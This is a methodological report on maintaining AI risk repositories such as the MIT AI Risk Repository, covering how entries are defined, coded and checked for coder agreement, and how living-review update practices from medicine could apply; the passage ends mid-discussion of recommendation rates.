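# Keeping AI risk repositories current, free of duplicates and graded by strength of evidence

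## What AI risk repositories contain and what a living review does

An AI risk repository is a public database of ways AI could cause harm, cases in which it reportedly has, or measures meant to prevent it. Universities, non-profit groups and intergovernmental bodies maintain these databases, and companies, auditors and governments use them, often to check a short list of their own against a longer one. Because the subject changes quickly, several maintainers describe their databases as "living", a term familiar from medical research. In a living systematic review, researchers gather all the research on a question by methods fixed in advance, then keep searching and revising as new studies appear. How much of that method works for AI repositories depends on what each one holds, which varies considerably.

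### What one row stands for

Each row of the MIT AI Risk Repository records a risk named in one of 74 documents that propose lists or classifications of AI risk. A team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland found the documents and copied out their categories and subcategories, which produced 1,725 entries (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Risk Repository*). The team then classified the entries by cause and by subject. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The subject classification has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from unfair discrimination to failures among interacting AI systems.

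The team built the repository because the literature had no common vocabulary. For example, one framework uses "privacy" to discuss models that leak their training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance. The frameworks also covered an average of only 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20, so a company that adopts a single framework will usually leave about two thirds of the subdomains unexamined.

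The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports additions of 13 documents and about 300 entries in December 2024, nine documents and about 600 entries in April 2025, and nine documents and about 200 entries in December 2025. The March 2026 paper describes this fourth version, and the repository's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the same total of 74 documents. This growth is a poor guide to whether AI has become more dangerous. Nine documents added about 600 entries in one round and about 200 in the next, probably because some documents divide the subject more finely than others.

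Each row in a mitigation database describes an action, such as commissioning a third-party audit or watermarking synthetic images. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* presents a database of 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks.

Incident databases are organized around events. Recent entries on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page include an Australian case in which medical transcription software reportedly added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record. Each incident has one or more reports attached. In September 2026 the newest incident was number 1697 and its report was number 7977. These are serial numbers, not totals, but they suggest that a count of reports can be much higher than a count of events. Incidents can also appear on the page years after they were first reported. One that appeared that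 month, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife, is based on a news story from October 2022.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, runs an AI Incidents Monitor and offers it to policymakers as an "evidence base". AIAAIC, an independent repository, covers controversies as well as incidents, so its total is not comparable with those of the other repositories. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* reproduces an undated description that puts AIAAIC's total above 1,000.

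AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have mapped more than 1,000 of them to categories of risk. An entry shows that a legislature or standards body has addressed a subject, but not whether the rule works.

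In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) describe a website that puts these collections side by side. A user picks a subdomain and sees the risks, incidents and governance documents that belong to it. They call the result "co-location rather than synthesis", and this caution is warranted because each incident is filed under one domain even if it spans several, and the governance documents lean towards the United States. A subdomain with many incidents and few laws is therefore only weak evidence of a regulatory gap.

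### The steps of a systematic review

A systematic review begins with a question and a protocol, a document that fixes the methods before anyone sees the results. This makes it harder to adjust the criteria to include favoured studies. The MIT team registered a protocol in April 2024 and disclosed two exclusion criteria added afterwards.

The team then searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint archives, using one query that combined terms for AI, frameworks and risk. They also drew on the reference lists of the documents they found, later papers citing those documents, and suggestions from experts. Together, these sources produced 17,288 unique records. The team screened titles and abstracts first, then full texts. Because software ranked the records by likely relevance, they could stop after screening 7,945. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43.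 Only 21 of these came from the database search, and the rest came from citations and experts, which suggests that this literature is scattered.

Reviewers then record the same details from every document in a standard form. For the MIT repository, these included each risk's name and description, in the source's own terms, and the page number.

In medicine, reviewers would at this stage appraise each study, checking, for instance, whether patients received the treatment at random or because a doctor thought it would suit them. They would then combine the results and rate the certainty of the combined answer, usually with GRADE, which runs from high to very low. The MIT procedure goes straight from extraction to classification. The team took an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the extracted risks into it, and changed the categories until every relevant risk fit. This is also a recognised form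 of synthesis, but it produces a set of categories rather than the estimate that a review of trials would produce.

A literature review describes the literature as it stood on the day of the search, which for the MIT repository was 4 April 2024. In a living review, the authors commit to repeating the search on a stated schedule, decide beforehand what kind of new finding will trigger a new version, and publish the date of the last search with each version. Adding documents from time to time is not enough, because additions that depend on who happens to write in can leave the original gaps unfilled. The MIT repository only partly meets this standard, because since 2024 its new documents have come from recommendations, which the team screens twice a year.

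### Claims and measurements

The larger difficulty lies in what there is to combine. Suppose four trials each estimate how much a drug lowers the risk of stroke. Trial *i* gives an estimate xᵢ with a variance vᵢ, which is small when the trial is precise. The simplest way to pool them, which assumes that the trials are independent and measure the same effect, weights each one by its precision:

pooled estimate = Σ(xᵢ / vᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 / vᵢ), with variance 1 ÷ Σ(1 / vᵢ)

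Pooling four equally precise trials cuts the variance to a quarter of a single trial's and halves the margin of error. A fifth trial can change the estimate, make it more precise or conflict with the earlier results.

Suppose four documents name the leaking of private data as a risk of language models. None gives an estimate xᵢ or a variance vᵢ, so there is nothing to average. A fifth document adds a row to the repository. It may describe the risk better or show that the concern has spread, but it doesn't make a leak more probable or more serious. If its entry was copied from an earlier list, it doesn't add an independent opinion either.

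Slattery and colleagues define a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with AI. They list likelihood, severity and interactions between risks among the things they could not capture. They also set aside 87 of the 1,725 entries because they did not describe a risk, including a heading that read "Governance - Regulation".

Percentages from the database are easy to misread because they measure what authors chose to write about. Of the classified entries, 62% concern risks that arise after deployment and 13% concern risks that arise before it. The welfare of AI systems appears in 3% of the frameworks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance on timing would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not cover. Yet they also suggest that regulators could design interventions around the split by cause, with training requirements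 for the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions (38% in their own results) and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI systems. The percentages are not a sound basis for that. If the source documents had divided human error into twice as many subcategories, the human share would have risen even though the risks themselves were the same.

Incident databases come closer to observation, since each entry records something that reportedly happened, but they lack the denominator needed to calculate rates. To turn 50 harmful errors by medical transcription software into a rate, one needs the number of appointments the software transcribed and an estimate of how many errors went unreported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which explains how a language model rates the severity of incidents from the AI Incident Database, notes that reporting is voluntary and the sample is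 therefore biased to some degree. Its severity scale also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

An auditor can use a catalogue to find that a company's risk register omits a whole subdomain, or that a concern which seemed new has been in print since 2016. Some entries are also backed by good studies, but nothing in the row distinguishes these from speculation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives AI assistants that use its site advice that would also help human readers. It tells the assistants to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness" and to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks, and it refers them to a separate expert survey for judgements of severity.

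### One risk, from a paper to a policy document

The privacy leak is a good test case because several sources have described it in turn. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks, some "established" and some "anticipated". One is that a model might reveal personal information retained from its training text.

PromptRiskDB, an unofficial website that republishes repository entries, has a copy of the resulting row, *Compromising privacy by leaking private infiormation* (the misspelling is in the entry). The risk is coded as caused by an AI system, unintentional and post-deployment. The description quotes the paper's statement that privacy violations "may occur" and includes its citation of a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, so the risk does have research behind it. But the extraction form had no field for which model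 such a study tested, how much text came out, or what it took to get it out.

The same group published a revised taxonomy in 2022, which is also among the 74 documents, so the leak has a second row with identical codes, PromptRiskDB's *Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information*. That row shortens the supporting citation to "[34]", which readers can't trace without the paper's bibliography. A third row, PromptRiskDB's *Risks to privacy*, also covers the leak, along with wider kinds of privacy abuse. It comes from a 2024 report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, apparently the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. The three rows therefore represent perhaps two independent judgements. The duplication already affects the possible defences that PromptRiskDB attaches to each entry. It lists 14 for the 2021 row and 12 for the 2022 row, though both describe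 the same risk.

A neighbouring entry, PromptRiskDB's *Compromising privacy or security by correctly inferring sensitive information*, opens with the words "Anticipated risk" and has the same post-deployment code. The code means that the harm would occur after release, but someone filtering a spreadsheet by that column could easily think the harm has already occurred.

Labels and totals also go out of date. The repository's website lists fraud as subdomain 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3, but the March 2026 paper reverses the two numbers. Anyone who joins two datasets by code alone therefore risks classifying fraud as cyberattacks and weapons. The December 2025 announcement gives a total of over 1,700 risks near the top, but over 1,600, from 65 frameworks, near the bottom. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page still had the lower figures in November 2026.

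Suppose a civil servant is drafting a paper on chatbots in public services. She filters the database for privacy, finds the three rows, and writes that research has identified three ways in which language models leak personal data. But the three rows describe the same risk. She also reports a named possibility as a research finding, which is partly right only because of a study she has not looked at. The oldest description dates from 2021, and only a test of the model her department means to buy can show whether it leaks data as readily.

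The civil servant's paper may also become a source for the repository. According to *About Us*, the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 cite the initiative's work, and the repository's sources include a 2025 document by Bengio and colleagues that appears to be the first of those reports. Her paper could qualify too if it proposes its own classification, broad enough to meet the inclusion criteria. The privacy leak would then gain another row, even though no one had measured anything new.

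## Setting the scope and defining an entry

Before they search for documents, the maintainers of a repository choose a question to answer, a definition of risk, rules for which documents qualify, and what a single row represents. These decisions partly determine whether a privacy leak takes up one row or four. Later readers see only the resulting spreadsheet, and each decision hides something from them.

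### The question and the protocol

Medical reviewers usually define a question by the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this format to AI incidents. Its questions specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the harmful event to count, and the time period. For example, when US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations per year does it encourage them or fail to discourage them? Such exact wording makes it easy to see what a question leaves out. A question about completed suicides among teenagers, for instance, excludes adults and attempts.

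The MIT team asked a broader question, roughly how existing documents classify the risks of AI. A catalogue of classifications works well for that question, but it can't be used to answer others that many users have, such as which risks are growing.

The team's protocol is on the Open Science Framework, a public site where researchers can deposit a dated plan. The team later added two criteria that exclude documents covering a single category of AI risk and documents about sources of risk or the process of assessing it. Slattery and colleagues explain that they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. This is a common reason, since reviewers often find that their first criteria let in too much, but the team had probably already seen some of the documents that the new criteria would remove.

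### Which documents qualify

To be included, a document had to be mainly about proposing a new classification of AI risks, and the risks had to be present across several locations and industries. The team excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials because pilot searches suggested that these would add a lot of screening but few useful documents. It also excluded non-English documents because it lacked the resources to retrieve and translate them.

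Including only frameworks available in English affects every percentage in the database. For instance, the finding that 3% of frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems applies only to those available in English.

The rule against single-sector documents matters most to specialists. A hospital that checks its risk register against the repository will find rows about false information, but probably little about how an error in a patient's record leads to the wrong treatment. If hospital-specific risks are missing, it's probably because the team didn't look for them. Slattery and colleagues suggest that people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, may do better with a taxonomy made for it.

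Excluding documents about a single risk probably does the most harm, because those are the documents in which researchers tend to measure things. The 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues behind the privacy-leak entry would not qualify, since it proposes no general classification. The repository therefore includes summaries of evidence but omits much of the evidence itself. This choice is defensible because a catalogue that admitted every paper on algorithmic bias would never be finished, but it makes the number of rows about a risk a poor guide to how well anyone has studied it.

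Written criteria also leave room for judgement. The 74 documents include *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, one of four key papers that the team used to check its screening, and a framework written for public administration. Including both may be right, since a paper can name specific risks under the heading of "sources", but someone who repeated the review using only the published criteria might decide differently.

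### What counts as one row

The team made a row for each category and subcategory that a document named. For example, a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues groups 20 specific risks into six areas, so it could supply up to 26 rows. The total of 1,725 rows therefore counts both categories and the subcategories within them.

The count of "1,725 risks from 74 documents" also includes 87 items that the team set aside as not being risks, some because they were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". Another 136 lacked the detail needed to classify them by cause. The team classified 1,480 by cause, which leaves 22 unexplained, and 1,506 by type of harm. Two of the 74 documents yielded no entries. The count therefore covers 1,725 extracted items from 72 documents, and about 1,500 of those items are usable for most purposes.

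The MIT group applied the definition earlier for its mitigation database. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reports that the researchers extracted an item only if it met their definition of a mitigation, and could then classify 815 of 831 items (98%). This gives a cleaner total, but outsiders can no longer see what the team rejected. Keeping rejected items in the file, clearly marked but excluded from the headline figure, would give users both a clean total and a record of what was rejected.

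A row can describe a risk instead of recording a phrase from a document. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) treats the leaking of personal data as one risk with three mechanisms: a model may reveal data that someone typed into it, reproduce data it memorised in training, or pass one customer's data to another. The taxonomy attaches tests to these mechanisms. It cites published benchmark results in which a 2023 version of GPT-4 disclosed email addresses it had been given in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. It has no test yet for leaks between customers and leaves that slot in the entry empty. In a repository built this way, the civil servant who found three rows on privacy leaks would probably have found one, which would list the measurements and show where tests are missing.

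*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) records each risk together with the use of AI that creates it, because the same system can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. The records are in a format that software can query. A maintainer who adopts this approach has to describe the uses as well as the risks, which takes much more work than copying a heading.

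Maintainers of incident databases have to decide how to record harm that nearly happened. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", as Mengesha and colleagues note, while the OECD monitor files events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. When the researchers checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so a user who doesn't filter out the hazards gets a total 58% higher than the incident count. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Most of the gap between the two databases probably comes from collection methods, since the OECD gathers news automatically and the AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports.

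### Sorting risks by cause and by harm

The MIT team built two classifications because some of its source documents explained how risks arise and others listed kinds of harm. Categories made for one purpose worked badly for the other.

The causal classification has three columns: entity (human or AI), intent and timing. Each has a third option, "other". The most common combination is an intentional human act after deployment (18% of entries), followed by an unintended act by an AI system after deployment (14%).

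Coders followed the wording of the source and did not try to work out the true cause. They coded the entity as human if an author blamed a biased hiring tool on the people who chose its training data, and as AI if an author wrote that the tool discriminates. The same problem can therefore appear under either heading.

The harm classification has seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
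3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Slattery and colleagues say that many risks span several domains, yet they put each entry in the single most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could go under misinformation or malicious actors, so a user who filters for one will miss entries placed in the other. A later study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), uses the same 24 subdomains but describes them as "designed to be mutually exclusive", although Saeri and Slattery worked on both papers.

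Incident databases have a different problem, incomplete labelling. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A count by category therefore includes only the incidents that someone has labelled.

### How "best fit" synthesis built the categories

The team adapted both classifications from existing ones over several rounds of coding, a method known as best-fit framework synthesis. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, but the choice of starting classification influences the later coding and the final categories.

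To classify causes, the team started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which combines two stages of timing with four kinds of cause to give eight routes to dangerous AI. Three authors coded a set of risks and found "cause" too vague, so they replaced it with "actor". After a second round, two authors cut every column to three options. Four experts and potential users then reviewed the scheme. One objected that a tool is not an actor, so the team changed "actor" to "entity". A reviewer also asked the team to record severity and probability, which it left for future work.

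Earlier drafts had separate codes for "both" and "unclear". To cut the columns to three options, the final version merges these codes into "other", which covers 25% of entries in the timing column. In that column, users can't distinguish a risk that exists before and after deployment from one whose author never mentioned timing.

For harms, the team began with Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy for language models. One author coded 100 risks and found that many concerned system failures, security holes or competition between developers, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. After the same author had coded another 100 risks and then the remaining 577, there were 23 subdomains. The team later added a 24th, for risks from interacting AI systems. Maintainers who add a category late should recheck old entries, because otherwise the new category will look rarer than it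 is.

The team kept revising until every relevant risk fit, so material that played no part in the revisions would provide a better test. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extended MIT's mitigation categories to cover responses to incidents, then tested them on 50 news articles that had been set aside. The categories were sufficient, but the researchers had picked the articles by keyword, and some of the incidents also appeared in their main data. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), researchers had a model label 100 mentions of risk in annual reports without giving it any categories. It classified 96 of the mentions, producing 107 labels. These fell into eight themes, all of which the existing ten categories already covered.

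### Would a second coder agree?

Categories that cover everything can still be hard to apply consistently. Three authors coded the MIT entries, with one person responsible for each entry and the team discussing entries where it seemed useful. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate extraction and coding would reduce error, and that they have not tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. Using one coder per entry takes less work than using two and may be more consistent, but with only one set of labels, nobody can tell how many depend on who assigned them.

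The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of entries on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

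Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 entries belongs to a category. The table gives two invented cases.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both say no | 40 | 88 |
| Only coder A says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only coder B says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.23 |

With the common category, each coder says yes to half the entries, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. With the rare category, each says yes to seven of the 100 entries. Chance agreement is then 0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 0.87, and kappa is only about 0.23, even though the coders agree on 90% of entries rather than 80%. Between them, they put 12 entries in the rare category but agree on only two of those, so filtering for that category gives a list that depends heavily on who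 did the coding.

Kappa tends to fall as a category gets rarer, even when coders are just as careful. With 24 subdomains, most are rare, so maintainers should publish the counts as well as kappa.

The MIT team's screening figures show why correcting for chance agreement matters. Before screening began, two reviewers judged the same 23 randomly selected records and agreed on 21, or 91%. Only about one in 87 of the 7,945 records the team later screened was read in full, so the 23 probably included no relevant records. If so, kappa was zero or slightly below. This has little effect on the selection, because both reviewers screened titles and abstracts independently, but the 91% is not evidence of reliability.

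### What tests of coders have found

Saeri and colleagues come closest to testing the MIT subdomains. They compared how human coders and the language model GPT-5.2 coded 500 passages from company documents. Agreement (kappa) on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 between humans and from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human.

Jaccard similarity measures how closely two coders' choices of risks match. It is the number of labels they share divided by the number that either used. If one coder marks privacy and fraud and the other marks privacy and security, the score is one third. Average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 between humans, and from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human. So people who agreed fairly well that a risk was present often disagreed about which one it was. Company passages are harder to code than most repository entries because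 they can mention several risks at once, but the scores are still too low to assume that the repository's own labels are reliable.

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o sort the MIT entries into the seven domains. Its answers matched 83% of the MIT team's labels. That would be a kappa of about 0.80 if the domains were equally common, but they aren't, so kappa is probably a little lower. Many of the mismatches were arguable. For example, GPT-4o put the use of a sound system for a purpose its creators never intended under malicious actors, while the MIT coder had put it under AI system safety. The result is encouraging for the seven broad domains, but it doesn't test the 24 subdomains, where confusion is more likely.

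Incident coders have done about as well. Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a model whether incidents matched a precisely worded question. Average kappa between humans was 0.56 for injuries and damage involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. Between the model and humans, it was 0.69 and 0.81 respectively. Mengesha and colleagues call this a sanity check because they had only three or four raters per topic and ran the model once.

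In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a second annotator who saw only the descriptions and the definitions of six classes matched the author's labels on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1.00. This was the right way to run the test, but 20 incidents are too few to estimate agreement precisely. Two coders who disagree on 14% of incidents in the long run, with a true kappa of about 0.82, would still have about a one in 20 chance of agreeing on all 20.

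A high approval rate can also hide disagreement, much as in the invented example of the rare category. For *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), groups of three annotators checked risks that a language model had written for various uses of AI. They judged 93% of the risks correct, but their agreement, measured by a related statistic, the intraclass correlation, was only 25%.

In several of these tests the model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) offers a partial explanation from a related task, labelling harmful conversations. Three models reading the same detailed definitions were unanimous more often than three human annotators, some of whom had picked one category where several could apply. But models can share a mistake, so their unanimity is weaker evidence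 than it looks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of a ranking of security weaknesses, makes sensible use of disagreements between models. The study had three models vote on the category of each of 6,639 incidents and marked those on which they split.

The MIT team could settle much of the uncertainty with a fairly small exercise. Two outsiders could each code about 300 entries using only the published definitions, with every entry from the rarest subdomains included. A table of their answers would show which pairs of subdomains people confuse, so users could search both.

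## Searching again and deciding when to update

Careful coding only helps with documents the maintainers have found, and new ones keep appearing. Slattery and colleagues report that all but five of the 74 documents in the MIT repository came out after 2020. Maintainers therefore have to keep searching and decide when the new documents they find justify a new version. Medical reviewers have worked on both problems for about three decades, and maintainers can learn as much from their failures as from their rules.

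### How fast reviews go out of date

*Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) cites a 2007 study by Shojania and colleagues of 100 medical reviews from 1995 to 2005. The median time before a review needed an update was 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years, 15% within one year, and 7% on the day they were published.

The spread matters more than the median, because an editor who updated every review after two years would, on these figures, have been too late for 23% of them and too early for the other 77%. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) recount in *When and how to update systematic reviews* that Cochrane, a network that has produced thousands of reviews of medical treatments, first aimed to update reviews whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority. The 7% of reviews that were already out of date when published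 had probably been delayed between the last search and publication. Cumpston and Flemyng ask that the search be no more than 12 months old when an update is published.

It isn't clear how well these figures apply to AI repositories, because a review of a treatment is out of date when newer trials would change its answer, and a catalogue has no single answer. The entries in the MIT repository have gone out of date much faster than its categories. The number of entries has more than doubled since the first release, while the team has added only one subdomain.

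### Ways of finding new documents

The most direct method is to run the original query again, limited to records added to the database since the last search. Reviewers can save the query and have new matches emailed to them. But the query may need new terms as vocabulary changes. The MIT query required a term for AI, plus "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy", plus "risk", "harm" or "hazard". A paper on the dangers of large language models would not match if no term for AI appeared in its title, abstract or keywords. If the team added "language model" to the query, it would also need to search records from before 2024. Cumpston and Flemyng advise running new terms back to the earliest records, since older papers that use them would otherwise be missed.

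Reviewers can also follow citations, backwards through reference lists and forwards to later papers. Forward searching suits a living repository well because anyone who proposes a new taxonomy of AI risks is likely to cite an earlier one. It works less well for finding government reports with few references, or papers by researchers in other disciplines who don't know the existing frameworks.

Experts can point reviewers to reports on ministry or think tank websites that appear in no database. Their suggestions depend on which experts the reviewers ask and what those experts happen to have read.

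In the first round of the MIT review, the team found 21 qualifying documents through the database search, 13 through citations and nine through experts, so relying on databases alone would have missed more than half. The databases were also the least productive source. They returned 13,171 records, or about 630 for every document that qualified, while citation searching and experts together supplied 4,192, or about 190 for each one. The team's stopping rule aimed to catch 95% of the relevant records, but only among those the query had retrieved.

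Researchers register clinical trials before the results are in, so medical reviewers can also see what is coming and plan for it. Maintainers of AI risk repositories can't do this, because nobody registers a framework in advance.

### When new material goes in

Cochrane's guidance for living reviews (2019) requires authors to search the main databases every month and offers two modes for publishing new versions. In one, the team publishes a new version only when it finds something likely to change the conclusions. Each monthly search then has one of three results. The middle column of the table shows how editors handle each result, and the right-hand column gives a suggested equivalent for a risk repository.

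| Result of the search | Cochrane review | Risk repository |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Editors change the search date shown to readers | Maintainers change the date |
| New evidence, unlikely to matter much | Editors approve the delay and tell readers how many studies are waiting | Maintainers list new frameworks whose risks all fit existing subdomains |
| New evidence, likely to matter | Editors warn readers that an update is coming, and the authors prepare it | Maintainers publish early, for example when a risk fits no subdomain |

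The monthly searches continue while a team prepares an update, so the team may be finishing one version as it collects studies for the next.

In the other mode, the team updates at fixed intervals, regardless of what it has found. Cochrane recommends this when authors expect a lot of new evidence. Among its pilot reviews, the one with the fastest flow of new studies had a new version every four months.

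It is easy to check whether maintainers have kept to a fixed update interval, but the schedule produces versions that hardly differ. Updating only when the new studies are important avoids this, though someone has to judge their importance, either by predicting their effect or by adding them and rerunning the analysis. Cochrane notes that nobody has established how large a numerical change should trigger a new version. Review authors also consider whether the new studies would change the certainty rating or the direction of the effect, and whether they cover treatments, patients or serious side effects that the review lacked.

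A busy team can nearly always find a reason to put off adding new material. Cochrane requires an editor to approve the delay. Most AI repositories have neither an outside editor nor a pooled estimate that would show whether a new document matters. For them, updating at a fixed interval is probably the better default, with an exception for finds that would change the categories.

### The 2016 checklist

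Garner and colleagues address the more general question of whether a given review is worth updating. Their three-step checklist, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, came from a two-day workshop of review authors, editors, statisticians and guideline developers.

1. Assess whether the question is still current, whether people use the review, and whether its methods were sound.
2. Look for new methods, new studies, and new information about the studies already included.
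3. Judge whether any of these would change the findings or the credibility of the review enough to justify the work.

A review can drop out at the first step because its question has been settled. For example, the World Health Organization recommended a new rehydration formula for children with diarrhoea after a 2001 review, and the formula won worldwide acceptance. If the question still matters but the review's methods were poor, Garner and colleagues advise starting again with a new protocol, because an update would keep the faults.

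At the third step, new methods alone can justify an update. A review of iron supplements in places with malaria had found "no significant difference" between iron and placebo. This could mean either that iron is safe or that the trials were too small to tell. When the authors updated the review and rated the certainty of the evidence, they could conclude with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

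Credibility is the most relevant criterion for AI repositories. A deworming trial of two million children found no effect on deaths, which a Cochrane review had already concluded. The reviewers added the trial anyway, because readers would have stopped trusting a review that left out such a large trial. Likewise, a well-known framework may add nothing to a risk repository's categories, but readers who can't find it will wonder what else is missing.

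The MIT repository passes the first step easily. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts more than 370,000 website users and 360 citations, and the main weakness in the methods, coding by one person, is fixable. New documents and new methods are available. It is hard to say in advance whether they would change the findings, but credibility is a strong reason to update, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative advertises a "comprehensive living database" and users will assume that it covers recent work.

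Garner and colleagues conclude that "mechanical rules appear unworkable", and they note that few people have tested the statistical tools for predicting when a review needs an update. Their conclusion is compatible with Cochrane's insistence on rules set in advance if the protocol fixes the dates on which a team must decide and what it must consider, but leaves the decision to judgement.

### What it costs

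Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six pilot projects, three of them at Cochrane. They interviewed 27 people and sent out monthly surveys between October 2017 and July 2018. The projects had between three and 300 records to screen each month. Review authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on the work, and information specialists, the librarians who run the searches, spent between 30 minutes and six hours.

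The amount of new evidence varied just as much. The team reviewing the Zika virus started with 101 studies and found 96 more, while the team reviewing delayed antibiotics found none. Only the team working on fruit and vegetable consumption in children published full new versions during the pilot, releasing two on a four-month schedule. A member of a team that issued frequent versions complained of "a lot of work for a diminishing return". The team reviewing blood thinners for cancer patients had chosen to wait for evidence that changed its conclusions, but found none.

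Several participants hoped that frequent small updates would take less time than occasional large ones, but this looks doubtful for searching. One information specialist said that the search for an ordinary update takes one to five days, after which "you are done for two years", while a living review takes a morning every month. Over two years, those mornings add up to about 12 working days. Any time saved would have to come from other stages, and Millard and colleagues did not compare the pilots with ordinary updates. The generally warm reception deserves some caution because the interviewers had also worked on the pilot programme. One Cochrane author still told them that the level of effort was "probably unsustainable" without extra resources.

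The MIT team's screening load would be near the top of the pilots' range. If half of the 13,171 database records dated from the two years before the search, which is only a guess, the same query would return about 270 records a month. At one new document per 630 records, that is roughly five a year. The true figures are probably higher because the field has grown, but most monthly searches would still find no new documents. Running the query every three or six months would require the same amount of screening and much less organisation.

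### The MIT record since April 2024

The MIT team has not published evidence that it has repeated its database search of 4 April 2024. Since then, it has relied on recommendations from a public form, contact with authors and conversations with other experts. When Slattery and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, the search was 23 months old, almost twice the limit that Cumpston and Flemyng set for updates in medicine. By December 2026 it was 32 months old. That limit did not apply to the paper, which is not a Cochrane review, but the database search is the part of the method that doesn't depend on who gets in touch, and it doesn't cover 2025 or 2026.

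The updates have also come less often than planned. In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it intended to publish one each quarter in 2025, but only two appeared. Its current schedule of two review cycles a year is closer to what it has managed. In August 2026, the Initiative's index of its website still listed December 2025 as the latest update. The team may have completed a cycle since then and found nothing worth adding, but visitors have no way of knowing. The risks page carried no search date in June 2026. A dated line like the one Cochrane's editors change every month would show whether the team had searched again.

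The additions also show that the original search missed at least seven eligible documents. Six of the 13 documents added in December 2024 date from 2018 to 2023, so they already existed when the search ran. So did one of the nine that the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced in December 2025, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Adding these seven to the original 43 makes 50, so the first release held at most 86% of the eligible documents available at the time. The real share was lower if others remain unfound.

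Better search terms would not have caught all seven. Several are government or think-tank reports, which academic databases often don't include. But Coghlan and Parker's 2023 journal article on harm to animals has "AI", "harm" and "framework" in its title, so the query should have matched it if it was in Scopus. It may have been among the 9,343 records that nobody screened, or a screener may have rejected it. The team could check the original search results for it to learn whether to fix the query or the screening.

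### Why fewer recommendations qualified

Between May 2024 and March 2025, people recommended 44 documents to the MIT team, and 22 qualified. From then until December 2025, they recommended 78, and 9 qualified. The share that qualified fell from 50% to 12%, a drop too large to be due to chance.

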